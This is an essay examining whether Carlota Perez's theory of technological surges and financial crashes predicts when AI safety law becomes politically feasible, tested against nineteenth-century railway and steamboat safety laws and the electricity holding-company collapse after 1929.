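# Do technological surges and crashes predict when AI safety regulation becomes politically feasible?

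## Perez's theory and what it would predict about safety law

In her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, the Venezuelan innovation scholar Carlota Perez argued that major technologies arrive in clusters, roughly once every half-century, and that each cluster goes through much the same sequence. Investors pour money into the new industries until a bubble forms and bursts. A slump follows, in which governments rebuild the rules of the economy, and then the technology spreads widely and brings a long period of growth. Perez calls this whole sequence, which lasts 50 to 60 years, a great surge of development, or surge. She counts five since the 1770s, beginning with the cotton mills and canals of England and running up to the computer.

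Her book is about growth and finance, but the sequence it describes could also help predict when governments will act on the dangers of AI. AI safety regulation means binding law for the developers of the most capable AI models, such as duties to test a model, report incidents, accept audits or hold a model back from release. If new rules tend to follow crashes, supporters of such laws should expect to lose while investment is booming, and should have their bills ready for the slump. Perez does not make that forecast herself, and deriving it from her theory takes some care because the rules she writes about mostly concern banks, monopolies and welfare.

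### From irruption to maturity

In *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (2012), Perez divides a technological revolution into two parts. The first is a group of new products, industries and networks whose costs keep falling. The second is a way of doing business that every other industry can copy, which she calls a techno-economic paradigm. It consists of the technologies, cheap inputs, infrastructure and working practices that become normal while the revolution lasts. Mass production was one such paradigm. It developed around cars and cheap oil but also changed how firms made houses and kitchen appliances.

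The surge opens with a phase called irruption. The industries of the previous revolution have run out of ways to raise productivity or find new customers, so the money they earn has nowhere profitable to go. Financiers, who can move funds quickly, turn to a small number of entrepreneurs working on something new. Perez dates the current surge from Intel's announcement of the microprocessor in 1971, according to the technology newsletter Stratechery, which quotes the 2002 book at length. At this stage the technology is, in her phrase, "a small fact and a big promise". Established firms, trained workers and existing laws all suit the older way of doing things and hold the new technology back. Perez thinks only loosely regulated finance can overcome these obstacles, and that the state has to step aside while it does.

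The next phase is frenzy. Early winners make fortunes, and soon investors have more capital than there are projects to fund. In *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (2009), Perez attributes part of investors' mistake to the fact that engineers, after twenty or thirty years of trial, really do know what they can build. Canal makers could confidently promise to join any two rivers, but investors mistook that technical certainty for certainty that the canal would be profitable. Buyers then stop caring about dividends and count on reselling their shares, and share prices stop tracking profits. In 1847, at the peak of the British railway boom, railway investment came to about 7% of national income. At the height of the internet boom, shares on NASDAQ, the American exchange that specialised in technology, sold on average for more than two hundred times earnings.

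Perez thinks this waste is useful because it pays for networks, such as railways and telecoms, that earn little until they cover most of their territory. Investors who wanted a steady return would not have paid for them. Irruption and frenzy together make up the installation period, two or three decades in which financiers decide where money is invested.

A crash ends the boom. The turning point follows, a period of recession or weak, uneven growth. If things go well, governments use this period to rebuild regulation, welfare and finance to suit the new technology, a process Perez calls institutional recomposition. Control of investment passes from financial capital, meaning investors who want quick gains, to production capital, meaning firms that make things and can wait years for a return.

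With the new rules in place, the surge enters synergy, the phase Perez also calls a golden age. Producers lead, with guidance from the state. After the Second World War, Western governments favoured suburban building, and the welfare state enabled workers to buy houses, appliances and cars, which gave mass producers the customers they needed. In the next phase, maturity, this prosperity starts to fade. Markets fill up, new products have shorter and shorter lives, and profits shrink. Companies merge, look abroad and accumulate cash they cannot use, which funds the next irruption. Synergy and maturity make up the deployment period.

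### Why a crash should make new rules possible

Perez's reasoning about the crash has a political side and an economic side, and the difference matters a good deal for safety law.

A boom makes it politically harder to restrain finance. Perez lists people who warned of trouble before 2008, including the economists Robert Shiller and Nouriel Roubini, and observes that nobody wanted to hear them while investors and governments were both enjoying the gains. The crash then brings losses and a recession, and exposes frauds that rising prices had hidden. In her account, popular anger usually then puts enough pressure on politicians for them to impose strict controls on finance. In an essay introduced on the *Publications* page of her website, she writes that the 2008 collapse also broke the myth of an ideal free market and brought the state back into an active role. She adds that this role includes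 favouring production and jobs and spreading the gains from growth, as well as restraining financiers.

The economic side of the theory concerns customers, because installation concentrates income at the top. Perez cites figures by the economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez in which the richest tenth of Americans took nearly half of all income just before 1929 and again just before 2007, against about a third in the 1950s and 1960s. The rich can pay for a bubble, but they cannot buy everything the new factories can make. After the crash, many businesses therefore have their own reasons to accept higher wages and public spending. In *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age?*, a roundtable discussion in strategy+business, Perez pointed out that after the Second World War even American business leaders supported high taxes, with a top rate of about 90% under President Eisenhower.

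Perez's political mechanism can apply to safety law. An angry public, a discredited industry and a government used to intervening ought to make any new rule easier to pass, including one about physical danger. Her economic mechanism applies much less. A welfare state gives a car maker customers, but a duty to fit better brakes mostly adds to its costs, unless fear of the product was keeping buyers away. So even if Perez is right about everything, there is reason to expect turning points to help safety law less than financial regulation.

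The political mechanism is also not guaranteed to work. Perez writes that politicians after a crash face pressure both from the majority who lost out and from the privileged who want to keep things as they are. In hard times, companies may also have a new argument against safety duties in particular, that a struggling industry cannot afford them. Turning points have accordingly lasted from two to 17 years, by the count in the strategy+business article. Perez suggests that resistance to Roosevelt's New Deal may be one root cause of the long stagnation of the 1930s, and she thinks it took the wartime experience of government and industry working together to make the welfare state acceptable.

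At the roundtable she also suggested that reform may need a crisis "truly felt as a crisis", and said that 2008 had not frightened enough decision makers. She gives a similar reason for the lack of financial reform after 2000, when the losses stayed largely within technology shares. This may well be right as history, but it is a problem in a forecast unless someone can say beforehand how strongly a crisis must be felt. Otherwise, whenever a crash brings no reform, one can say that people did not feel it strongly enough, and no outcome could count against the claim.

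### The five surges and their dates

The start years and crashes below come from Perez's 2009 paper, and the turning points come from a chart in her 2012 article.

| Surge and leading countries | Start | Crash | Turning point | Golden age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution (Britain) | 1771 | 1793 | 1793–97 | Great British leap |
| Steam and railways (Britain) | 1829 | 1847 | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
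| Steel and heavy engineering (Britain, US, Germany) | 1875 | 1890–93 | 1890–95 | Belle Époque in Europe, Progressive Era in the US |
| Oil, cars and mass production (US) | 1908 | 1929 | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | Post-war boom |
| Information and telecommunications (US) | 1971 | 2000 and 2007–08 | 2007 to an unknown date | Not yet, in Perez's view |

The crashes can each be dated to a single year, roughly 1793, 1848, 1893, 1929 and 2001, but they differ in kind. The 1890s crash was several crashes, in Argentina, Australia and other places where London investors had financed railways and ports. Perez treats the American crashes of 2000 and 2007–08 as two stages of one event.

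The last row is the least settled. In her 2002 book, Perez treated the dot-com crash as the turning point, which would have put the golden age just after it. By 2019, in a post that Stratechery reproduces, she was comparing the present to the 1930s, with two frenzies in the past and no golden age yet. Stratechery's article suggests instead that the golden age did happen, in the two decades when Apple, Google, Amazon and others grew on the networks the bubble had paid for, and that the surge has since reached maturity, though its author is not sure. In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (2025), an interview by the Oxford development scholar Amir Lebdioui, Perez held to her position, saying that the installation period and the turning point were both the longest on record. She described AI as the latest addition to the computing surge.

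### What governments rebuild, and what Perez leaves open

Perez does not think that technology determines the outcome. She writes in the 2009 paper that the sequence is "not to be interpreted mechanically", and her website's outline of her next book, *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, describes turning points as times of socio-political choice. Her standard example is mass production, which Hitler's Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and the Western democracies all adopted for very different ends. Stratechery concludes that synergy is amoral, because a government can align itself with a new technology to watch and censor its citizens, and it cites China as a current case. For AI, this means that a strong state response after a crash may not be protective.

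Perez also does not claim that output or prices rise and fall on a fixed schedule. That idea belongs to the long wave, a supposed cycle of about 50 years also named after the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev. Perez coined "great surge" to break with that idea and uses the term only for the spread of a technology through an economy and a society, so statistical doubts about long waves affect her theory less directly than Kondratiev's. In 2015, she recalled that her work began with a suspicion that upswings and downswings depended on whether institutions matched the technology of the day.

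Perez told Lebdioui that, in researching her new book, she had found three areas in which leading states made major changes before each golden age. First, they set a direction for innovation and gave themselves the revenue and competent civil service to pursue it. Second, they dealt with the powerful by regulating monopolies, tying finance back to production, and keeping enough agreement among national elites and enough stability abroad for the rest to work. Third, they reversed the inequality of the installation years through welfare and public investment in infrastructure, science, education, health and security.

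The list does not include protection against dangerous machines, unless one reads it into "health and security". The closest she comes in the interview is saying that more things are technically feasible than socially acceptable, that more are socially acceptable than profitable, and that the state often settles the resulting conflicts between business and society through regulation. A safety law is one way to mark the limit of what is socially acceptable, so her scheme has room for it. But the scheme gives no reason why legislators would set that limit after a financial crash rather than after, say, a train wreck. Perez has no theory of safety law, so a failed forecast about safety law would not refute most of what she argues.

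### A forecast that can fail

To test the idea against history, one needs terms that can be checked in a statute book.

A safety law is a binding rule meant to prevent physical or catastrophic harm from a technology. This includes rules on how often steam boilers must be inspected, but not rules on a railway company's share sales, fares or purchases of rivals, even when the same scandal also led to a safety law. If a statute does several things, only its safety provisions count. A company's voluntary promises do not count.

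Political feasibility is the chance that a binding measure is enacted in a given period. This chance cannot be observed directly, so it must be inferred from laws passed, votes and vetoes. A bill that passes a legislature but is vetoed was closer to feasible than one that never got a hearing. This evidence misses bills that were never introduced, so a decade with few bills may mean that supporters saw no hope of passing one or that few people were interested.

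Under those definitions, the forecast is that legislatures pass safety laws for a surge's main technology mostly at its turning point and rarely during the installation period. Three tests can disprove it.

The timing test is whether safety laws cluster at turning points. Some would fall there by chance, and Perez's dates allow a rough estimate of how many. Her turning points cover 2 of the 46 years of the railway surge, 5 of the 33 years of the steel surge and, on the American dates, 14 of the 63 years of the mass-production surge. If lawmakers passed safety laws at a steady rate, about 4%, 15% and 22% of them would fall within those turning points, so the actual shares must be clearly higher to show a cluster. A law passed during deployment is weak support at best, since Perez expects an active state in those years too, while a run of laws during installation is direct evidence against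 the forecast.

The timing test has almost no statistical power for the current surge. If the turning point opened in 2007 and has not closed, it covers 19 of the 55 years since 1971. If it opened in 2000, it covers 26. Every AI safety law so far falls inside the turning point with either start date. The test can be informative about AI only if AI belongs to a newer surge with its own crash.

A law passes the order test if the crash came before both the law and the political push behind it. For example, a bill that had a majority in the spring and became law in the winter, after an autumn market crash, would pass the timing test but fail the order test. Even a law that passes the order test might be entirely due to another event, such as an accident in the same year, so the record of what legislators were responding to matters as much as the sequence of events.

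The content test is whether the law deals with the technology's dangers and not only with its finance. A turning point that produced only banking laws would support Perez's theory but would give supporters of AI safety regulation no useful information.

Perez's theory is easier to apply in hindsight. She acknowledges that smaller booms and busts usually come before the big one, and in the computing surge these busts came in 1983 and 1987. Both looked alarming at the time, but markets recovered fairly quickly and investors ended up more confident than before. Someone applying the theory in the autumn of 1987 could reasonably have announced a turning point, and would have been 13 years early by one of Perez's datings and 20 by the other. Her signs of a major technology bubble, investment concentrated in the new technology and prices detached from the real economy, can be measured during the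 boom. But only the length of the recovery shows whether a particular fall in prices was the crash that ends the installation period.

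## Railways and steam power, 1838 to 1893

Britain's railways are a good early test of the forecast because private investors built them, Parliament debated them almost every year, and the speculation of the 1840s ended in a clear crash. Perez places the turning point of that surge in 1848–50. Parliament passed the earliest of the main railway safety laws before the boom and the most important one about forty years after it. If a crash makes safety law easier to pass, these laws should instead date from 1848–50 or soon after.

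### Inspectors before the boom

On 15 September 1830, the day the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, the politician William Huskisson fell onto the tracks and died of a leg injury that night, according to *The story of HMRI* (2022), a history of the railway inspectorate by Britain's rail regulator, ORR. Parliament set up the inspectorate ten years later, after a complaint about monopoly.

*Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain* (Bailey, 2003) reports that traders petitioned the House of Commons in 1839 against the London and Birmingham Railway. Parliament had assumed that anyone could pay a toll and run their own engines on a company's track, but a select committee found that a rival could not in practice get water for an engine or a platform for its passengers. The committee also thought that safety required a single management on each line. Because this meant accepting a monopoly,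 the committee wanted the state to supervise the companies.

The Railway Regulation Act of 10 August 1840 allowed the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, to send inspectors onto any railway and to collect accident returns. Nobody could become an inspector within a year of having been a railway director (vLex, *Railway Regulation Act 1840*). The new Railway Department had a staff of three: a statistician, an engineer and a lawyer.

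A second Act, the *Railway Regulation Act 1842* of 30 July, gives "the Safety of the Public" as its purpose in the preamble. It let the Board postpone the opening of a line that an inspector thought dangerous. This was a strong power, but once the line opened, inspectors could only investigate accidents and recommend changes.

The crash theory cannot easily explain these Acts by the earlier railway mania of the 1830s. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, describes that mania as huge and wildly speculative, but writes that people came to see it as a success for investors. It therefore left no ruined and angry public.

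William Gladstone's Act of 1844 came just as the next boom was starting. Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, faced railway bills that would have lengthened the network by half, and he wanted the state to be able to cut fares and buy companies out. The railway interest fought him, and his diary entry for 3 July records his anger at what the companies had done that day. His cabinet colleagues were indifferent or hostile, and the prime minister, Robert Peel, preferred to rely on the threat of competition.

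Parliament kept his powers over fares and purchase but weakened them until they hardly mattered. They could not be used for 21 years, and then only against lines earning more than 10% a year. By 1865 railways were earning about 4%. The Act did change people's lives through the "parliamentary train". Most passenger companies had to run at least one train each weekday that stopped at every station, travelled at 12 miles an hour or more and charged no more than a penny a mile, in carriages with seats and a roof. Apart from requiring a roof and sides, the law dealt with prices and service.

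### The mania and the railway commission

In 1846, at the height of the boom, Parliament passed 263 Acts for new railway companies, which proposed 9,500 miles of track but built only about two-thirds of it. Promoters had typically promised to build for £20,000 a mile and take in £2,000 a mile in yearly revenue. Odlyzko estimates that costs ran 50 to 100% higher than promised and that the new lines took in only £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. The best-known index of railway shares fell 64%, from 167.9 in mid-1845 to 60.5 at the end of 1849. Early in 1849, it came out that George Hudson, the "Railway King" who ran several lines, had falsified accounts and stolen from shareholders.

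By then all the conditions that Perez describes were present. Many middle-class families had lost money, the country had been through a banking crisis in 1847, and the most famous man in the industry had been proven a fraud. Parliament had also created the Commissioners of Railways in August 1846, and any stronger safety powers resulting from the crash would have gone to them.

The commission began badly. Ministers introduced the bill at the very end of the session, and only 66 members were present when the Commons agreed to it, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Hansard also records that James Morrison, a draper and MP who had argued for railway regulation since 1836, objected that moving the Board of Trade's existing powers to new commissioners would do little good. Ministers promised more powers in the next session, but their 1847 bill failed. The commissioners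 blamed pressure of other business, while the MP George Bankes said that landowners and railway companies had all opposed it.

In 1848, at the start of Perez's turning point, Bankes moved to abolish the commission, arguing that it cost too much. The Board of Trade had once supervised railways for a little over £3,000 a year, while the commission's estimate for the year was £13,522. Henry Labouchere, defending the commission for the government, said that official suggestions had greatly reduced accidents and that there were now thousands of miles to inspect. Gladstone sided with Bankes, saying that the commission had been set up to do new work and had never been given any. The *Railway Regulation Act, 1851* (Irish Statute Book), dated 7 August, abolished the commissioners and returned their powers to the Board of Trade.

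The inspectors therefore kept their powers after the crash but gained no new ones. The slump added pressure to limit public spending, which weighed against a stronger regulator.

Whether the 1846 commission came before or after the crash depends on how the crash is dated. Share prices had been falling since the summer of 1845, but railway investment was still rising in 1846, and Perez dates the crash to 1847. The order matters little for safety, because the commission brought no new safety powers.

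### Forty years of advice, then Armagh

Over the following decades, inspectors began to press for three measures. The block system divides a line into sections and keeps a train out of each section until the one ahead has left it. Without it, railways waited a set number of minutes between trains. Interlocking connects points and signals mechanically so that a signalman cannot set them to conflict. Continuous brakes act on every carriage at once, and automatic ones also apply themselves if the train breaks in two.

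The Board of Trade advised railway companies to adopt interlocking, the block system and better brakes long before Parliament made them compulsory. Among the accidents of 1870, inspectors attributed 60 to missing interlocking, 43 to the lack of the block system and 10 to weak brakes, according to figures read out in the Commons and printed in Hansard. A Royal Commission that sat from 1874 to 1877 recommended giving the Board power to enforce its advice. In August 1877 the Board sent all companies a circular urging them to agree on a proper brake without delay. After a crash at Wennington Junction in 1880, an inspector complained that the Board had told companies more than twenty years earlier that passenger trains needed more brake power.

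Parliament responded in the 1870s by making companies report. An 1871 Act gave inspectors formal powers to investigate accidents, as ORR notes, and further Acts required returns on signalling in 1873 and on brakes in 1878. Francis Channing, a Liberal MP, told the Commons in 1886 that these returns had some value but were untrustworthy. The Somerset and Dorset line had declared that it used the block system when an official in Bath was actually arranging by telegraph where trains should pass.

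Channing was moving a bill to give the Board the compulsory powers that the Royal Commission had recommended and a government bill of 1884 had proposed. The debate in Hansard shows how companies resisted, though few openly opposed safety. Sir Joseph Pease, of the North-Eastern Railway, said that companies were already adopting everything in the bill, that nobody had yet settled which brake was best, and that working the block system cost the Great Northern about £120,000 a year. Henry Robertson, a railway promoter, argued that managers would stop feeling responsible for accidents if officials chose the equipment, and that poor lines in Wales and Ireland could not raise the money. Channing had already countered such arguments by citing the London and North-Western, perhaps the most important line in the country. Nearly half of its rolling stock still had an outdated brake, and its chairman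 had reportedly said that only a madman would trust his safety to an automatic one.

Supporters of the bill could cite the number of railway workers killed in accidents, which Anthony Mundella, then President of the Board of Trade, put at 6,584 in eleven years, or about 600 a year. Opponents could reply that the block system already covered 92% of double track and that only six passengers had died in train accidents in 1885. Mundella sympathised with the bill but warned against moving responsibility from directors to officials. The bill did not become law.

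On 12 June 1889, an excursion train carrying about 940 people, many of them Sunday school children, stalled near the top of a long slope outside Armagh in Ireland. The staff uncoupled the rear ten vehicles, meaning to take the front five on and come back for the rest. The brakes worked only while connected to the engine, so uncoupling released them on the rear vehicles, leaving only a hand brake and some stones to hold them. They rolled back a mile and a half into the next train, which had set off because twenty minutes had passed since the first train left.

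The Board's inspector, Major-General Charles Hutchinson, counted 78 dead and 260 injured in his report of 8 July, which is reproduced in Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002). ORR gives the final death toll as 80. Hutchinson concluded that an automatic brake would in all probability have prevented the collision. He had told the company much the same in 1878, after a similar accident with the same type of brake. According to an MP's question in Hansard, the company used block working on 23 of its 518 miles.

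Even then the law was not certain to pass. Six days after the collision, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, by then President of the Board of Trade in a Conservative government, told MPs that the government had promised to bring in no new controversial bills that session, though he hoped this one would not count as controversial, according to Hansard. His first bill included a clause on the couplings that linked wagons. Shunters had to step between the wagons to fasten them, and the buffers crushed a number of men every year. Hansard records that by 23 July he had met "very large and persistent opposition" to that clause and offered to drop it, but one member's objection still held up the bill for the day.

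Hicks Beach then withdrew the bill and brought in a shorter one. At its second reading on 2 August, he quoted Hutchinson's finding and asked for power over "recalcitrant" companies. Another Liberal, John Brunner, answered that passengers would be safer if decisions about carriages, couplings and brakes stayed with the people who understood them. In the Hansard record of the debate, members often mentioned accidents, inspectors' reports and workers' hours, but never mentioned falling share prices or fraud. The Act received royal assent on 30 August, 79 days after the collision. It allowed the Board to order block working, interlocking and automatic continuous brakes on passenger lines.

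The Armagh accident explains when the law passed, and decades of inspectors' reports explain its contents. A third condition was that much of the industry had already paid for the equipment. Figures given to Hicks Beach in June implied that about 60% of rolling stock on English lines met the Board's brake standard, so the new costs fell mainly on the companies that had lagged behind. Parliament left couplings out of the law. Every wagon owner would have had to pay for new ones, and coupling accidents killed people one at a time.

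### Farmers, freight rates and brakemen

The United States had its own railway crash in September 1873, when the bank Jay Cooke & Company, which had been selling bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, failed. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, and dozens of railroads went bankrupt in the depression that followed. Perez's dates place the Panic of 1873 in the late maturity of the railway age, and she does not treat it as the crash of either surge. But it followed a huge speculative boom in American railway building, so it is fair to ask whether safety law came after it.

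Price regulation began before the panic of 1873 and spread after it. Farmers in the Midwest, many of them members of a society called the Grange, wanted limits on what railroads and grain warehouses could charge. Illinois passed the first of these "Granger laws" in 1871 and a stronger one in the spring of 1873, before the panic. Iowa and Wisconsin followed in 1874. The depression then worked against the laws. Railroads successfully argued that rate limits were driving capital away from a struggling industry, and by 1878 Minnesota, Wisconsin and Iowa had all repealed or replaced theirs.

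Congress acted only after the Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that states could not regulate rates on journeys between states. The Interstate Commerce Act of February 1887 required "reasonable and just" charges, banned secret discounts and created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulatory commission. The Act came fourteen years after the 1873 panic and did not deal with physical safety.

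American railwaymen meanwhile died in large numbers. Most freight cars had link-and-pin couplers, which a worker joined by standing between two moving cars and guiding a metal link by hand. Brakemen stopped the train by walking along the roofs and turning a wheel on each car. Eli Janney had applied for a patent on a better, automatic coupler in April 1873, and Channing told MPs in 1886 that several American states already required safety couplings by law. However, state laws could do little about freight cars that crossed the country.

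President Benjamin Harrison asked Congress for a national law in his first annual message, in December 1889, comparing the danger railroad workers faced to that of a soldier in wartime. In his 1892 message, he cited the new commission's statistics, which showed that accidents had killed 2,660 railroad employees and injured 26,140 in the year to June 1891. Coupling caused nearly 16% of the deaths and over 36% of the injuries, or roughly 420 and 9,400. Falls from trains and engines, a constant risk for men working hand brakes on the roofs, killed another 500 to 600 a year. Railroads were also using 47 different styles of coupler.

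President Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act on 2 March 1893, two days before he left office. It required automatic couplers and enough power brakes for the engineer to control the train without brakemen on the roof. The House of Representatives had passed a version of the bill in 1892, and the stock market did not collapse until May 1893, though one large railroad, the Philadelphia and Reading, had failed some days before the signing. The panic delayed the law's effect. Congress had set a deadline of January 1898, and the Interstate Commerce Commission extended it to 1900 after railroads pleaded that they were short of money.

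### Steamboats, the panic of 1837 and the act of 1838

The steamboat laws look at first like the best evidence for a link between financial crashes and safety regulation, but the first of them also followed two deadly explosions. American banks stopped exchanging their notes for gold and silver in the Panic of May 1837. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, killing well over a hundred people, and in June the *Pulaski* blew up off North Carolina, killing another hundred or so. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July.

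Politicians who urged the law cited the explosions. In his annual message of December 1837, President Martin Van Buren discussed the banks at length but took up steamboats separately, citing the number of "distressing casualties" that year. The campaign also began before the panic. After the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis in February 1830, killing between 30 and 60 people, Congress asked the Treasury to investigate boiler accidents. President Andrew Jackson called for action in 1833. The financial crisis may have weakened owners' resistance, but Jackson's and Van Buren's arguments about steamboats did not depend on it.

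The 1838 law required regular inspection of hulls and boilers but set no standard for inspectors to apply, and the owner paid the inspector for each certificate. Explosions continued, including one on the *Lucy Walker* near New Albany, Indiana, that killed over 100 people in October 1844. Congress did not replace the law until 30 August 1852, after a run of disasters that included a fire on the Hudson steamer *Henry Clay* a month before. The new Act required pressure tests for boilers, limited their steam pressure, and set up federal inspectors who licensed pilots and engineers. The United States had no financial panic that year or in the few years before.

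### Scoring the laws

The table applies the timing, order and content tests to each law. The turning points are Perez's, although she gives only British dates for the railway surge.

| Law | Timing | Order | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat Act 1838 (US) | Fail | Fail: campaign began by 1830 | Pass |
| Railway Regulation Act 1840 (UK) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Railway Regulation Act 1842 (UK) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
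| Gladstone's Act 1844 (UK) | Fail | Fail | Mostly fail: fares and state purchase |
| Railway commission 1846 (UK) | Fail, by two years | Depends on the crash date | Fail: no new safety powers |
| Steamboat Act 1852 (US) | Fail, by two years | Fail: responded to explosions and fires | Pass |
| Granger laws 1871–74 (US) | Fail | Mixed | Fail |
| Interstate Commerce Act 1887 (US) | Fail | Fail: rate campaign began before 1873 | Fail |
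| Regulation of Railways Act 1889 (UK) | Fail, by one year | Fail | Pass |
| Safety Appliance Act 1893 (US) | Pass | Fail: campaign began by the 1880s | Pass |

Two of these scores depend on dates that Perez would treat as approximate. The 1889 Act misses the turning point of the steel surge, 1890–95, by one year, and the 1893 Act falls inside it. With a year's leeway either way, both would pass on timing, but neither would pass on order, because the campaigns came before even the financial crisis of 1890. Even the pass on timing is generous, because railways were the leading technology of the previous surge, whose turning point ended in 1850. The forecast would therefore have been for Parliament and Congress to act about forty years earlier than they did.

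### What did follow the boom

Perez's case is much stronger when judged on what her theory covers. The mania tripled the length of British railways, from 2,240 miles in 1844 to 6,890 in 1851. Many investors would not have funded the lines had they known the returns, but the lines remained for public use. In 1851 the Great Exhibition in London drew about six million visits, many by people on cheap excursion trains. A select committee examined railway mergers in 1852–53, and an Act of 1854 barred railway companies from giving some customers undue preference over others. In the United States, Congress created a permanent regulator after the crash of 1873, as Perez would expect, but only after a long wait.

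Even so, the railway case fits the pattern of surge, crash and regulation only loosely. The penny-a-mile fare dates from before the crash. The committee recommended discouraging mergers, but Bailey finds that between 1850 and 1875 the London and North Western and the Great Western alone absorbed 52 other companies. Fares fell and travel grew for several reasons, including the large number of competing lines.

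One better argument for a link with safety is that rules made for economic reasons can leave behind officials who collect evidence of danger and keep asking for action. Britain created its railway inspectors in 1840 because of a complaint about monopoly, and Hicks Beach quoted their reports after Armagh. In the United States, a campaign about freight rates led in 1887 to the commission whose figures Harrison used to ask for safer couplers. The safety law followed 49 years later in Britain and six years later in the United States, so the argument does little to help predict when a law will pass.

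## Electricity, the motor car and the crash of 1929

The railway laws followed several financial crashes on two continents, so the effect of any one crash is hard to isolate. Electric power and the motor car are easier to compare because both industries went through the American stock market crash of October 1929. Congress rewrote the financial rules for power companies within six years of the crash but left car design to the manufacturers for 37 years.

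### Electrical safety rules before the crash

Britain had safety rules for electricity long before 1929. Parliament passed Electric Lighting Acts in 1882 and 1888, and under them the Board of Trade, which already inspected the railways, issued regulations to protect the public from electric lines. Perez puts electricity in the surge that began in 1875 and dates its crash to 1890–93, so both Acts fall in the installation period, when safety laws should be rare if the forecast is right.

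New York acted after a series of deaths. Telegraph, telephone, burglar alarm and electric light companies had all hung wires above the same streets. In October 1889, a Western Union lineman died on the wires in front of a lunchtime crowd near the Tweed Courthouse. According to History News Network, Mayor Hugh Grant ordered the electric companies to shut off their high-voltage alternating-current arc lights and to remove or repair the overhead wires. In *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison, October 22nd, 1889*, the engineer Harold Brown gave Edison a list of victims and counted six in New York in five weeks. Brown was campaigning against alternating current, which Edison's rival George Westinghouse sold, so he had a motive to blame it for as many deaths as he could.

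Fire insurers wrote the most detailed rules, since they paid when bad wiring burned a building down. New York's insurers published a wiring standard in October 1881, according to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999). The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* followed in 1897, after a conference of electrical, insurance and architectural associations agreed on it. The drafting committee sent its draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment, according to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*. The code became law only where a city or state adopted it, but it gave legislators a finished text.

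State utility commissions came next, at the industry's own request. Samuel Insull, Edison's former private secretary, took over the small Chicago Edison company in 1892 and cut its price from 20 cents a kilowatt-hour to 2.5 cents by 1909. He wanted each company to have a legal monopoly, with a state commission setting its rates. The alternative was public ownership. *From Insull to Enron* (Cudahy and Henderson, 2005) reports that cities and towns ran about 400 power systems in 1896 and more than 1,250 a decade later. In 1907 the power companies' trade association adopted Insull's position.

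By July 1907, Wisconsin had extended its railroad commission's powers to electricity. The legislature did not force the law on existing companies because it feared they would call it a seizure of property, but companies that stayed out risked worse treatment from the cities, according to the Wisconsin Court System's *Articles on Wisconsin legal history*. New York set up its commissions the same year, and almost all states had begun to regulate electric companies by about 1920, according to Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*. The financial panic of October 1907 cannot explain the Wisconsin law, which came a few months earlier. In any case, the new commissions dealt mainly with rates and accounts.

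### How a utility pyramid worked

A holding company exists to own shares in other companies. Insull created one, Middle West Utilities, in 1912 to buy power companies outside Chicago. Small-town power companies could not borrow cheaply or employ the best engineers, and a large parent company could help them do both. James Bonbright and Gardiner Means, who studied holding companies in 1932, gave them much of the credit for the country's efficient electrical systems. They also called the companies' almost complete freedom from regulation "a major public menace".

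The way the companies raised money was dangerous. A holding company could buy shares with money from selling its own bonds, which paid fixed interest, and preferred stock, which paid a fixed dividend but often carried no vote. Just over half of the ordinary voting shares, called common stock, gave control of a company. A second holding company could then take control of the first in the same way.

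Suppose a power company has $160 million of plant, financed half by bonds at 5%, a quarter by preferred stock at 6% and a quarter by common stock. Above it are two holding companies, one above the other, financed in the same proportions. Each owns half the common stock of the company below it, and every company pays out all its profit. An investor could control the whole $160 million by buying half of the top company's common stock for $312,500.

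| Company | Total money raised | Common stock | Left for common stock if the plant earns 7% | Left if the plant earns 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | $160 million | $40 million | $4.8 million (12%) | $1.6 million (4%) |
| Lower holding company | $20 million | $5 million | $1.6 million (32%) | Nothing |
| Upper holding company | $2.5 million | $625,000 | $700,000 (112%) | Less than nothing: it cannot pay its bond interest |

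In the good year the plant earns $11.2 million and pays $6.4 million to its bondholders and preferred stockholders. Half of the remaining $4.8 million goes to the lower holding company, which owes $800,000 on its own bonds and preferred stock, so its common stockholders earn 32%. In the bad year the plant earns $8 million. After the same $6.4 million in payments, $800,000 reaches the lower company and just covers what it owes, so the upper company receives nothing and defaults. The power company is still sound, and its customers would notice no change.

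Real holding-company pyramids were often taller, some with as many as ten layers, and by the early 1930s three groups controlled about 47% of the electricity that investor-owned companies supplied, according to EBSCO's *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)*. Insull chaired boards that controlled utilities in 32 states. The groups operated across so many states that state regulation became ineffective, according to the encyclopedia article *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*.

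Insull also sold shares and bonds to his customers, partly to turn people who might vote against him into part-owners. The number of people in Illinois who held utility securities rose from 50,000 in 1919 to nearly 500,000 by 1921. The sales pitch was "if the light shines, you know your money is safe." This was not true of a holding company's bonds, as the example shows. Selling to so many people protected Insull politically while prices rose, but it also meant a collapse would hurt a very large number of voters.

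### Insull's collapse and the laws of 1933 to 1935

Courts appointed receivers to run Insull's group in late 1931 and 1932. The failure wiped out the holdings of 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders, according to Cudahy and Henderson. Across the industry, 53 holding companies with $1.7 billion of securities went into receivership or bankruptcy after the crash, and another 23 defaulted on interest payments, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*. Franklin Roosevelt used Insull's failure to argue for corporate reform in his 1932 presidential campaign. The scandal had this political effect even though Insull and his executives were later acquitted in all their criminal trials.

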